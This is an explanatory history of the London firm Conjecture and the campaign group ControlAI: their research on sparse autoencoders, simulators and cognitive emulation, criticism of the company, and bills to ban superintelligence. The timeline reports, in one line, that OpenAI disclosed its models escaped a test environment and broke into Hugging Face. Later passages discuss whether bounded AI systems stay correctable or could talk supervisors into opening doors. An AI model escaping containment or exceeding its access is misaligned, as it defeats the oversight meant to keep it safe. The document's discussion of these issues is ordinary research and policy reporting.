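# How Conjecture and ControlAI went from alignment research to campaigning for a superintelligence ban

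## The organisations, the people and the sequence of events

Conjecture was a London company that set out in 2022 to do alignment research, technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend and stay correctable. ControlAI is a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humanity across nearly all domains. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, announced that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, whose founder, Andrea Miotti, had once worked at Conjecture. The two were separate organisations with different legal forms and different work. They existed side by side for more than two years, linked by a small group of people.

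### Conjecture, ControlAI and MIRI

Leahy founded Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour in March 2022, and they announced it on 8 April. Conjecture (2022) proposed to combine experiments on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, with conceptual work on problems such as deception by an AI system. Some of the experiments were in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes, by examining its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it produces as it processes an input). The founders thought that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would probably come out of present machine-learning methods and might come soon. They therefore wanted to study existing models with "the ultimate problem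 of aligning superintelligence" in view.

Conjecture's founders chose to set up a for-profit company with products on the market. They reasoned that a company could raise money quickly, and that attracting more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported the mission. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders say they kept complete control. If so, any later change of course was formally their decision, though any need to raise more money would have limited their freedom in practice.

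ControlAI has no shareholders. In Britain it is a private company limited by guarantee, which has members instead, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt organisation that may make lobbying its main activity. According to its *About Us*, it writes policy and draft laws, gets press coverage, makes videos, runs campaigns and influences policymakers. In *Superintelligent AI*, the group claims that, by its own count, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024 and has the support of over 125 UK lawmakers for its campaign. It argues for a ban on the grounds that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that if anybody builds it anywhere, the result could be human extinction.

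The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is about two decades older than Conjecture and ControlAI. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its best-known figure is its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Like Conjecture, MIRI started with research on how to make advanced AI safe. By 2023–24 it had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development and had begun to prioritise governance and public communication. MIRI never had venture investors or products, so comparing the two helps to test whether the troubles of a start-up explain Conjecture's path.

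### A ban, a pause and binding regulation

ControlAI says it is campaigning because of extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. People who share this worry do not all ask for the same law.

A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no end date. A pause halts some kind of development for a limited time or until a condition is met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI, a movement that began in Utrecht two months later, wants a temporary halt, at least until people know how to build such systems safely.

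Binding regulation means rules with legal force on the most powerful AI systems, and it may or may not include a ban. In spring 2026, with ControlAI's backing, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would regulate AI without banning its development. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would give a minister emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk, and data-centre operators could challenge the decision in the High Court.

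An American bill of September 2026 combines all of these. In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, propose to ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place, and have that agency monitor powerful systems afterwards. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban would be permanent but cover only superintelligence, whereas the pause would be temporary but cover advanced AI in general, so a company with no plans to build superintelligence could accept the ban indefinitely and still find the pause ruinous.

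How much a ban forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the definitions differ. The Sanders and Casar bill covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would ban a system merely as capable as people, which is an AGI in the usual sense. (The Los Angeles Times describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability, which would leave out one that only matches it.) The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the UK Parliament, covers AI systems that can cause serious damage to national security because they can neutralise, get round or displace the human authorities. This definition, reproduced in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), makes no comparison with human intellect.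 ControlAI's campaign material uses a looser phrase, AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which would work badly as a legal definition.

By ControlAI's reasoning, a law that applied only once a superintelligent system existed would come too late. The UK bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting precursors, which are the capabilities, resources or inputs that count as steps towards superintelligence.

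ControlAI wrote that bill (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which is one brought by a legislator who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day the bill was presented that ministers would not support it, though they were considering narrower national security measures. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to reconsider, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI also advised on the American bill, if a Turkish news report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, is correct.

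### The people

Leahy was Conjecture's chief executive from its founding until 2026. He advised ControlAI before joining it and is now its US director. The Nonzero podcast's *The Ideology Behind AI* (2026) introduced him in July as ControlAI's US executive director. Black, his co-founder, had already worked with him on open language models. Alfour, the third founder, wrote much of Conjecture's argument with Leahy and defended it in debate with outside researchers. Alfour's profile on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, now also lists a post on ControlAI's mission to secure an international prohibition on superintelligence.

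Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* confirms that he previously worked at Conjecture, and his Alignment Forum posts show this move. The earlier posts include transcripts of debates between Conjecture's founders and outside researchers, such as a December 2022 conversation in which Leahy explained his pessimism to Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The later ones include *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan premised on extinction risk.

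Adam Shimi also worked for both organisations. In 2022 he managed Conjecture's scheme for independent researchers, which included an incubator for newcomers to conceptual alignment work, and ControlAI lists him as a policy researcher. Chris Scammell and the three founders wrote Conjecture's review of its first eight months, according to *Conjecture (org)* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this community publishes.

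Five of these six people signed *The Compendium*, a 2024 collection of arguments about the race to AGI and how to avoid catastrophe. Leahy's announcement on LessWrong names himself, Alfour, Scammell, Miotti and Shimi, but not Black, one of the founders. All five had taken part in Conjecture's work, and one was by then running ControlAI.

### Leahy before Conjecture

Leahy was a student in Germany in 2019 when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it at first declined to release in full. He tried to reproduce it from his dormitory room. In July 2020 he, Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online collective that first aimed to replicate GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and give the result away. EleutherAI published the Pile, a very large collection of training text, in December 2020, followed by the models GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J-6B that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February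 2022. GPT-J-6B was the largest open-source GPT-3-style model when it was released.

Two months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Leahy and Black announced Conjecture, a company that worried about where such models would lead. Part of the connection, according to their announcement, is that if the first AGI will be a scaled-up descendant of current models, people who want to align it need practice in training and studying current models. The founders had got that practice at EleutherAI, and Conjecture promised to use it "without pushing the capabilities frontier", that is, without making the most powerful systems more powerful. EleutherAI also brought people to the subject. Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast with Leahy as its guest, introduced the collective as a gateway through which people interested in machine learning learned about alignment. The introduction leaves out the fact that the collective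 also made capable models available to anyone.

The founders did reverse themselves on one matter, the open publication of research. EleutherAI existed to publish, while Conjecture kept its work private by default and internally reviewed anything it did share, for fear of infohazards, findings that could do harm if they spread. So Leahy had accepted before he entered politics that some AI work should not circulate freely. He also doubted that the standard method of making chatbots behave, which uses human ratings of a model's answers to steer its training, changed the underlying model. In early 2023 he compared it to putting a smiling mask on something that was not becoming any less alien.

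### The sequence of events

- July 2020: Leahy, Black and Gao found EleutherAI.
- June 2021: EleutherAI releases GPT-J-6B.
- February 2022: EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B.
- March 2022: Leahy, Black and Alfour found Conjecture, and announce it on 8 April.
- Late 2022: the founders and Scammell publish a review of Conjecture's first eight months.
- February 2023: Leahy and Alfour propose cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI that reasons in humanlike, inspectable steps within known limits.
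- March 2023: Leahy signs the open letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: he signs the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: he attends the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and campaigns with ControlAI for a pause on AGI.
- 2024: Miotti and colleagues publish *A Narrow Path*, and the five authors publish *The Compendium*.
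- November 2024: ControlAI starts the count of its briefings to lawmakers.
- December 2024: Conjecture publishes a roadmap for what it calls cognitive software.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- March 2026: Leahy announces the end of Conjecture and his move to ControlAI.
- Spring 2026: Sobel proposes the emergency shutdown amendment.
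- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
- 8 September 2026: Sobel presents the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill in the United States.
- 13 November 2026: the date set for the UK bill's second reading, its first debate in the Commons, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

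The campaign began while Conjecture was still operating, so it is hard to explain as something the staff turned to after the company failed. Leahy was signing public appeals when Conjecture was a year old, ControlAI was campaigning by that autumn, and Conjecture was still publishing product plans more than a year later. The company's end may well have determined when Leahy left. Fear of superintelligence was present from the start, since the April 2022 announcement already treated aligning it as the ultimate problem. Between 2022 and 2026 the proposed remedy changed from research that might make superintelligence safe to a law that would stop everyone from building it. This change has several possible explanations. The founders may have revised their beliefs about how soon the danger would come or how hard alignment is, their research may have failed, they may have run short of money, or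 their position outside the few companies that build the most powerful models may have made politics a better use of their resources.

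## Conjecture's research in 2022

### The launch plan

The research programme that Conjecture announced in April 2022 had three parts. The first was a new way to describe large language models, which the founders proposed to treat as simulators of many kinds of text rather than as agents with goals. The second was interpretability methods that would still work on models with billions of parameters. Conjecture planned to locate and edit single facts inside a model, train one language model to label the parts of another, and study how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, in which researchers would compare the field's approaches, translate between them and look for ideas that people had abandoned too soon.

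Investors put in roughly $10 million in 2022. Besides the Collisons, Karpathy and Bankman-Fried, they included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the investor Daniel Gross, and Arthur Breitman, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Tezos. (Alfour had previously run a company that developed software for Tezos.)

The day after the launch, Adam Shimi (2022) invited questions on LessWrong in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, and Leahy answered most of them. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, asked why the company needed products. He said that donors in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, seemed to have plenty of money for alignment, and that profitable AI products tend to speed up competition. Leahy replied that the founders had wanted at least ten million dollars quickly, whereas charitable funders mostly gave small or medium grants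 and attached more conditions than venture capitalists did. He added that the strategy would change if such donors offered $200 million a year. Within five years, he wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment.

Leahy expected that largely separate teams could easily build and sell subscription software based on Conjecture's own language models without taking researchers away from alignment. He thought there were so many opportunities that the company would barely have to compete. He was less sure how to convince outsiders that Conjecture was not joining the race to AGI. Its website called it an artificial general intelligence company, wording that he described as overzealous and promised to change, and he admitted that he had no concrete way to prove its intentions to other companies.

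### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's most influential research was *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022. Other teams have since improved the method and applied it to far larger models. The report's experiments are the best evidence against the view that Conjecture's research failed.

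They addressed the difficulty of interpreting a neural network's individual neurons. Each layer represents what it is processing as a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, for which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had recently found evidence. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, called a feature, in the space of activations and letting these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts matter to any one piece of text.

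The difficulty appears even in a layer with two neurons. Suppose the layer represents French text by the direction (1, 0), legal text by (0, 1) and sport by (0.6, 0.8). A passage about sport that activates its feature at strength 2 produces the activations 1.2 and 1.6. French at strength 1.2 together with legal at 1.6 would produce exactly the same activations. The activations alone don't determine which features are active, because there are three unknown strengths and only two numbers. If features are assumed to be sparse, meaning that few are active at once, sport is the more likely explanation.

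A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to make this choice, and it has to learn the directions too, since nobody tells it what they are. It takes the activations y, computes a list c of feature strengths, and rebuilds the activations from them:

c = ReLU(Wy + b), ŷ = Dc

W, b and D are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one learned feature direction, and the set of columns is the dictionary. Leaving out scaling constants, training minimises

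‖y − ŷ‖² + α · (sum of the strengths in c)

The squared term is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the rebuilt activations match the real ones. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and α sets its weight. The researchers fixed the length of every column of D at 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long columns.

In the example, both readings have a reconstruction loss of zero. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 for sport and 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 for French plus legal, so training favours sport. The penalty also introduces an error. If the autoencoder gives sport a strength of 1.95 instead of the correct 2, the mismatch adds 0.0025 to the loss and the penalty adds 0.195, which together are slightly less than 0.20. At an α of 1, the strength with the lowest loss is 1.5, and from 4 upwards it is zero, so the autoencoder finds nothing.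 With α at zero, the two readings have the same loss. α therefore has to fall within a certain range.

To test whether the method recovers true features, the researchers made artificial data whose features they already knew. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and mixed about five at a time, with some directions more common than others and some tending to occur together. After training autoencoders on about 15 million mixtures, they found the learned direction closest to each true direction and averaged the similarities. The match was close for values of α between about 0.03 and 0.3, and for dictionaries from the right size to eight times that size. This surprised them, because an autoencoder could in principle rebuild the data well without finding the directions that had generated it, as happened when the penalty was too weak.

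Results on a real language model were much less clear. The team trained a six-layer model with about 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text and applied autoencoders to its activations. They had no list of true features to compare with, so they relied on indirect checks that had worked on the artificial data. For example, a dictionary with more entries than there are true features should contain some that never activate, and two dictionaries that have both found the true features should agree. In the real model, even the largest dictionaries had no unused entries, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. Taken at face value, the lack of unused entries implied more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 dimensions in its main internal channel, or nearly 400 per dimension. The researchers warned that extracting so many features from the largest models might cost more than training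 the models.

Sharkey later reviewed the report and blamed two mistakes for part of the trouble. The team had probably not trained the autoencoders on the language model for long enough, and it had divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, which weakened it as the dictionary grew. He also regretted printing the figure 100,000, which many readers took too seriously. A follow-up in April 2023, on a tiny model with 64 neurons in each layer, gave results much more like those on the artificial data. By June, outside researchers had reproduced the artificial-data experiments, writing their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary.

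Sparse autoencoders then spread quickly. In autumn 2023, two teams used them to extract readable features from real language models. Sharkey supervised one of these projects, and Anthropic ran the other, which split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. OpenAI later trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, despite the concern in the 2022 report that the method might be too expensive for large models. Conjecture deserves only part of the credit, since Anthropic researchers were already working on something very similar when the report appeared. Sharkey estimates that the report brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

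Doubts about the method have grown since. Sharkey already thought that the features were probably too fine-grained, that they may not be the ones the network uses, and that a list of features does not explain how they interact. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the standard quality scores were broadly similar to those for trained models across model sizes and layers. A good score may therefore reflect patterns in the text and in the method more than anything the model has learned to compute. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) returned to the 2022 approach of using artificial data with known features. It reproduced several weaknesses that researchers had seen in language models, including poor results when the features are used to detect a given concept, and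 a gap between how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations and how good its features are. It also found that one more elaborate type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones. The method is still useful for exploring a model, but these results make it a weak basis for certifying that a powerful system is safe, which alignment would eventually need from it.

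### Polytopes and simulators

Before sparse autoencoders, Black, Sharkey and others at Conjecture tried another way around polysemanticity. They proposed that the basic unit of a network might be a region of its activation space rather than a neuron. Many networks consist of units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. For example, a network with one input x might compute max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1). Below 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on and the output is x. Above 1 both are on and the output is 2 − x. The function is a straight line wherever the same units are on. With many inputs, each on-off pattern defines a flat-sided region, called a polytope, in which the network is a linear function.

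The network processes all activations in the same polytope in the same way, which is a reason to expect them to have related meanings. The team did find less polysemanticity in polytopes than in neurons. But describing a network by its polytopes is unwieldy, since just 20 units allow up to about a million on-off patterns. In November 2022, in *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, Conjecture (2022) rated the practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible", because the idea had not enabled interpretability researchers to do anything new. The company also thought it had spent too long polishing the paper. Its December report went back to treating features as directions, the approach that other laboratories took up.

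The simulators account came from two people at Conjecture who wrote jointly as janus. A language model trained only to predict text learns to continue an advertisement, a quarrel or a physics lecture in the appropriate style. On this view, the model is a simulator, and the characters and processes it produces are simulacra. The model need not share a simulated character's goals. For example, it can continue both sides of an argument between a priest and an atheist without being committed to either. This view shifts the focus of alignment from what the model wants to which characters a prompt can produce and how they would behave.

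The post was popular, and even Conjecture's critics in 2023 thought the idea helpful overall, especially for newcomers. They objected that most researchers working on language models already thought along similar lines, and that the post ended with bold claims and little evidence, such as the suggestion that a model which took on the character of a superintelligent AI would then be superintelligent. Conjecture largely conceded the first point, saying that experienced researchers had not found the framing useful and that months of work had gone into a single post. The post describes models that only predict text. Developers now follow that stage with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, so the post probably explains less about current systems than about those of 2022. Its authors left Conjecture at the end of that year.

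The history and philosophy work produced essays on why alignment is hard and why it needs many different approaches. Conjecture judged that these essays mostly pointed at the problem without solving any of it. The interpretability work also produced some smaller results. For example, in the LessWrong post *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black argued that standard matrix algebra could extract readable concepts from a model's weights.

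### The infohazard policy and Refine

In July 2022 Conjecture published an infohazard policy that put its default secrecy in writing and bound all employees. The company's main worry was that a result useful for alignment might also help others build more powerful AI sooner. Staff might not know what colleagues on other projects were doing, or even that a project existed. Leahy, as infohazard coordinator, had access to everything. The founders published the policy partly so that outsiders could hold them to it and partly because they hoped other organisations would copy it. By November none had publicly done so, and Conjecture knew of only one that had privately adopted something similar.

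At the launch, Leahy had defended the change from EleutherAI's habits. He said that the collective had never released everything, and had published its models because it thought they would help researchers more than they would speed up the AI race. Making secrecy the default meant considering harm before publication, when the company could still prevent it, but it also kept outsiders from judging some of Conjecture's arguments. In the launch discussion, a reader asked how interpretability tools for language models would carry over to more general systems. Leahy said that he expected them to, but that explaining why might be an infohazard and needed internal review first. Another reader later asked what the review had decided and got no answer. The problem grew more serious once cognitive emulation became Conjecture's main project, because the company withheld much of the detail.

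Conjecture published its work on sparse autoencoders, the research that proved most useful to others, early and in rough form. In Sharkey's view, the policy of releasing quick, unpolished results was partly vindicated because two teams could then build on the report in parallel. Outsiders cannot tell whether the work Conjecture withheld included anything as useful or as dangerous.

Refine, Shimi's incubator, aimed to get new ideas from outside the company, and Conjecture put no commercial demands on the researchers who joined. Shimi looked for initiative more than experience, since he thought that people who knew the field well might have fixed ideas about it. Five people took part in the only cohort, and most said that the main benefit had been a better understanding of the field and its hardest problems. Conjecture concluded that Refine had not produced the radically different research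 agendas it was meant to generate, and had no plans for another cohort.

### The retrospective of November 2022

The retrospective is unusually blunt for a company trying to raise money and hire people. Conjecture wrote that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It said it had found no new method for making networks more interpretable, and that its coordination with others had not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety. It was pleased with its computing infrastructure and its support for two London training programmes for alignment researchers, but did not count either as direct progress.

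Some of the failures concerned money. Senior staff had spent much more time than expected on the established alignment funders, and for a few months the company had shaped its research to appeal to them, which slowed the work. In April, Conjecture had expected revenue to come easily without disrupting research. By November, the founders thought they should have built products earlier and concentrated on venture capital. They set up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to try out software. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that month, but the company wrote that money for alignment had been short even before "recent events".

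Conjecture also changed how it did research. It replaced long projects with short experiments and faster publication, and several lines of work with one unifying agenda. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) also posted the text on the Alignment Forum, where outside researchers questioned parts of it. Alex Flint argued that alignment research had always been slow, and that those who made progress had studied the problem for a long time. Ben Pace, of LessWrong, thought that selling products could be "the beginning of the end", since it might take three to five years of concentrated effort to become profitable, but he had expected worse of the team. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the broad verdict that Conjecture had not touched the hard core of the problem.

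In a passage that bears directly on the later move into politics, the founders wrote that they had at first dismissed the idea that coordination was tractable, but that their opinion had changed a great deal since March and they were now working on it directly. By coordination they meant cooperation between alignment laboratories, public debates about research disagreements, and talking to machine-learning researchers who had never heard a strong argument for alignment. They did not mention laws. The debates that Miotti later posted were part of this effort. Within eight months of its launch, Conjecture had judged its technical work a disappointment and begun to think that persuading people might be worth the time.

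The sparse autoencoder report came out about three weeks after the founders said they had no new interpretability method. By then they were already settling on a new agenda, which became cognitive emulation, and many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change. Conjecture moved away from its most successful line of research just before others showed how much more it could do. This may not have mattered by the founders' standard, since they wanted results that clearly worked on alignment itself, and sparse autoencoders have not produced any.

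### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They advised people to choose most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture as employers, and funders to hold back until Conjecture improved its governance and research. They had sent the company a draft, and they published its reply in full. Conjecture's leadership called the assessment a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. It complained that most of the content came from confidential talks in August 2022 with about 15 people who advised FTX's charitable fund on grants. The critics replied that over 90 per cent of the content rested on public information and their own impressions, and removed two details.

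The critics thought that all of Conjecture's published work combined would fall short of a workshop paper, which faces a lower bar than a full conference paper. They found the posts unclear about assumptions and confidence, and selective in their evidence. Conjecture agreed in its reply that its output had been weak and pointed to the retrospective. Much of the criticism therefore holds, but the judgement of the work as a whole does not, because the critics examined only three posts in detail (polytopes, simulators and the infohazard policy) and mentioned the sparse autoencoder report only in passing. A commenter objected that a laboratory making risky bets should expect many misses, and that the sparse autoencoder report and the work on matrix algebra had already changed what several independent researchers were doing. The critics accepted this as a point in Conjecture's favour. In fairness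 to them, they were writing months before the papers that made sparse autoencoders famous.

The critics' argument about scaling holds up better. Conjecture had grown to at least 22 people before it had a promising direction, and the critics warned that a large staff makes it harder to change course, because managers have more to manage and people defend their own projects. The reply did not address this. Leahy's answers at the launch support the critics, since he described rapid growth as the aim while the research agenda was still open. The retrospective also admitted to months of wasted effort. The commenter estimated that only about eight people had worked on public research, which weakens headcount comparisons with other laboratories but not the argument that Conjecture grew too early.

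The most serious charge, and the hardest to assess, is that Conjecture lacked candour. The critics wrote that it had presented itself to investors as mainly a product company while telling alignment funders that safety came first, and that it had overstated its standing in the field to policymakers. They relied on confidential sources and gave no details that anyone could check. The commenter, who had spoken to current and former staff, had heard that Leahy was open with investors about extinction risk. The critics noted that both accounts could be true if investors heard about the mission but came away thinking that products were the main business. The allegation remains unproven. The critics also cited Leahy's claim, as a student, to have reproduced GPT-2. His model turned out weaker than the smallest original, but he corrected the claim publicly in 2019, and it is weak evidence about the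 company.

The critics also objected to Conjecture's governance, and this objection did not rely on confidential sources. The founders held a majority of the votes, investors held about a third of the company, and the critics believed that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn the infohazard policy. When Conjecture launched, a reader had asked what would keep it on humanity's side if it built a safe AGI. Leahy replied that no reliable mechanism existed and pledged to stay in control. The critics suggested a board of outside advisers that would take over the voting rights if AGI seemed close or investment passed a set limit. Their criticism was sound, because Conjecture's safeguards depended on trust in its founders. They also feared that weak product sales would push Conjecture into training ever larger models, but this did not visibly happen before the company wound down.

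Conjecture's reply also addressed the charge that Leahy had worsened the AI race through EleutherAI, some of whose members had gone on to work at Stability AI, a company that released powerful models openly. The leadership answered that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone who cared about the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and oppose the companies trying to build it. The reply came nearly three years before Leahy left for ControlAI. The critics responded that other laboratories worried them too, but that pointing to those laboratories did not answer their concerns about Conjecture.

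## Cognitive emulation and the end of Conjecture

When the critics published their assessment in June 2023, Conjecture had already replaced its mixture of projects with cognitive emulation, or CoEm, its plan for AI that reasons in humanlike, inspectable steps. Leahy and Alfour set out the plan in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), dated 25 February and subtitled *A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. The short text contains five design principles and an argument that systems built on them would be safer. The founders left out almost all technical detail because they did not want to help companies that were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, so outsiders could not examine the method.

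### Humanlike reasoning without a copy of the brain

The name suggests an older idea, whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a person's brain and simulate it on a computer. Some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, think this would be relatively safe, since a faithful copy of a decent person should behave like that person. But nobody would understand the copy any better than the original. Leahy and Alfour wanted a system whose workings people could follow, so they proposed emulating thought processes without simulating the brain itself.

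For example, a person adding 47 and 38 in columns adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A program that follows these steps emulates the person's reasoning, whether it runs as ordinary code or on a neural network. A network that reaches 85 by a calculation nobody can trace is also right, but its users have less reason to trust its next answer.

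In *Cognitive Emulation*, Leahy and Alfour used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is much human intuition. They accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it was and why. Their model was the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors by default and makes programmers mark any code that gives up this guarantee as "unsafe". They did not mention that a mistake in unsafe Rust code can corrupt the rest of the program. The label therefore helps a programmer find the fault but does not contain the damage.

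They also wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", which requires more than transparency. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on rules that its designers had largely written themselves, but it searched up to 200 million positions a second, which no person does. DeepMind's AlphaZero later became much stronger by playing against itself, without anyone writing down its chess knowledge. Leahy and Alfour cited the two systems when they conceded that their approach would be slower, since Deep Blue had needed a lot of specialised human work and was still the weaker player. They thought the trade-off worthwhile because people know from long experience roughly how human minds go wrong, and have no such experience with other kinds of mind.

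### Boundedness and alignment

The proposal aimed for boundedness, meaning that people could say in advance what a system cannot do. Alignment concerns what a system tries to do. An aligned superintelligence could still do almost anything, and people would be safe only because it did not try to harm them. A chess program on a computer with no network connection is safe whatever its goals. If a bound holds, a mistake about the system's goals can do only limited harm. Leahy and Alfour believed that bounding a system would be far simpler than aligning one.

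Tests alone can't establish a limit on what a model can do. Users of GPT-3 kept discovering new abilities and new kinds of failure long after its release. Even if a model fails at a task a thousand times, the next prompt may draw out the ability. The curves developers use to predict how a model's average error falls as it grows don't show which abilities will appear. The founders therefore wanted the limit to follow from how the system was built.

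They chose the range of human ability as the limit because laws, contracts and companies all assume that everyone involved has roughly human abilities. They argued that ordinary regulation would fail for an AGI because no one can ensure that it stays within the limits that regulation takes for granted. To test whether a developer had built a CoEm, they proposed replacing some of the people in any arrangement that involves people with CoEms and checking whether it still works in much the same way.

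One listed topic of Leahy's June 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking was whether anyone could build an AI exactly as intelligent as a human. Such a limit is hard to set partly because nobody knows where human ability ends. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. The commenter added that some people are persuasive enough to talk a guard into opening a door. So a system could stay within human limits and still be dangerous to the people supervising it.

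Bounded systems would still need some alignment. Leahy and Alfour wanted theirs to be roughly as corrigible as people, so that users could redirect and correct them. They expected this to come fairly naturally with humanlike thinking, since scientists, paid workers and video game speedrunners all work hard at quite arbitrary goals. They thought emotions, values and desires could mostly be left out. But paid workers follow instructions partly because they want the wage. If a system had no desires, something else would have to make it follow instructions, and Leahy and Alfour did not explain what in their proposal. Alfour had also co-written a post called *Human decision processes are not well factored*. If that is true, it will be hard to separate human reasoning from the rest of human psychology.

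The plan was for developers to build CoEms of near-human ability and use them for research on epistemology, the study of how people come to know things, and on more formal approaches to alignment. The results might then apply to superintelligence, though the CoEms themselves would never be superintelligent. All this had to happen before anyone deployed an ordinary, opaque AGI.

But human researchers are already bounded to the human range, and they have not solved alignment. Conjecture's staff had said as much three months earlier. CoEms would speed up the work mainly by being cheap, fast and numerous, which would also make it harder to keep them within the human range. If 1,000 copies each work at ten times human speed, they do 10,000 years of human work in a year. A commenter also worried that many fast copies could amount to a civilisation with thousands of years to think. Leahy and Alfour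 wrote that they did not expect human thinking to remain reliable through very long periods of self-improvement, but they did not say how many copies, or what speed, a bound should allow.

In a footnote, the founders softened their claim that CoEms would limit themselves to a safe range, saying instead that the design would "allow the user to limit" them. A careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster. The founders acknowledged that they had no solution to misuse. They hoped only to make a safe outcome possible, whereas they thought the current approach would always lead to catastrophe.

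### One task, step by step

The proposal contains no worked task. The example here is invented, but it is the kind of office work that Conjecture later offered to automate. A company needs 400 chairs by 1 March for at most £30,000, and three suppliers have sent quotations by email. A language model working end to end would process the three emails and output a recommendation, perhaps with reasons attached. A CoEm might divide the work like this:

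1. A small language model extracts the unit price, delivery charge and delivery date from each email and enters them in a form. The log marks this step as Magic.
2. An ordinary program checks that every number on the form occurs in the email it came from. If one doesn't, the program stops and asks a person.
3. The program does the arithmetic. Supplier A charges £72 a chair and £900 for delivery, which makes £29,700. Supplier B charges £68 and £3,500, or £30,700. Supplier C charges £70 and £600, or £28,600, but can't deliver until 20 March.
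4. A written rule removes B for exceeding the budget and C for being late.
5. A language model drafts a short explanation from the completed form, without access to the emails. The log marks this step as Magic too.
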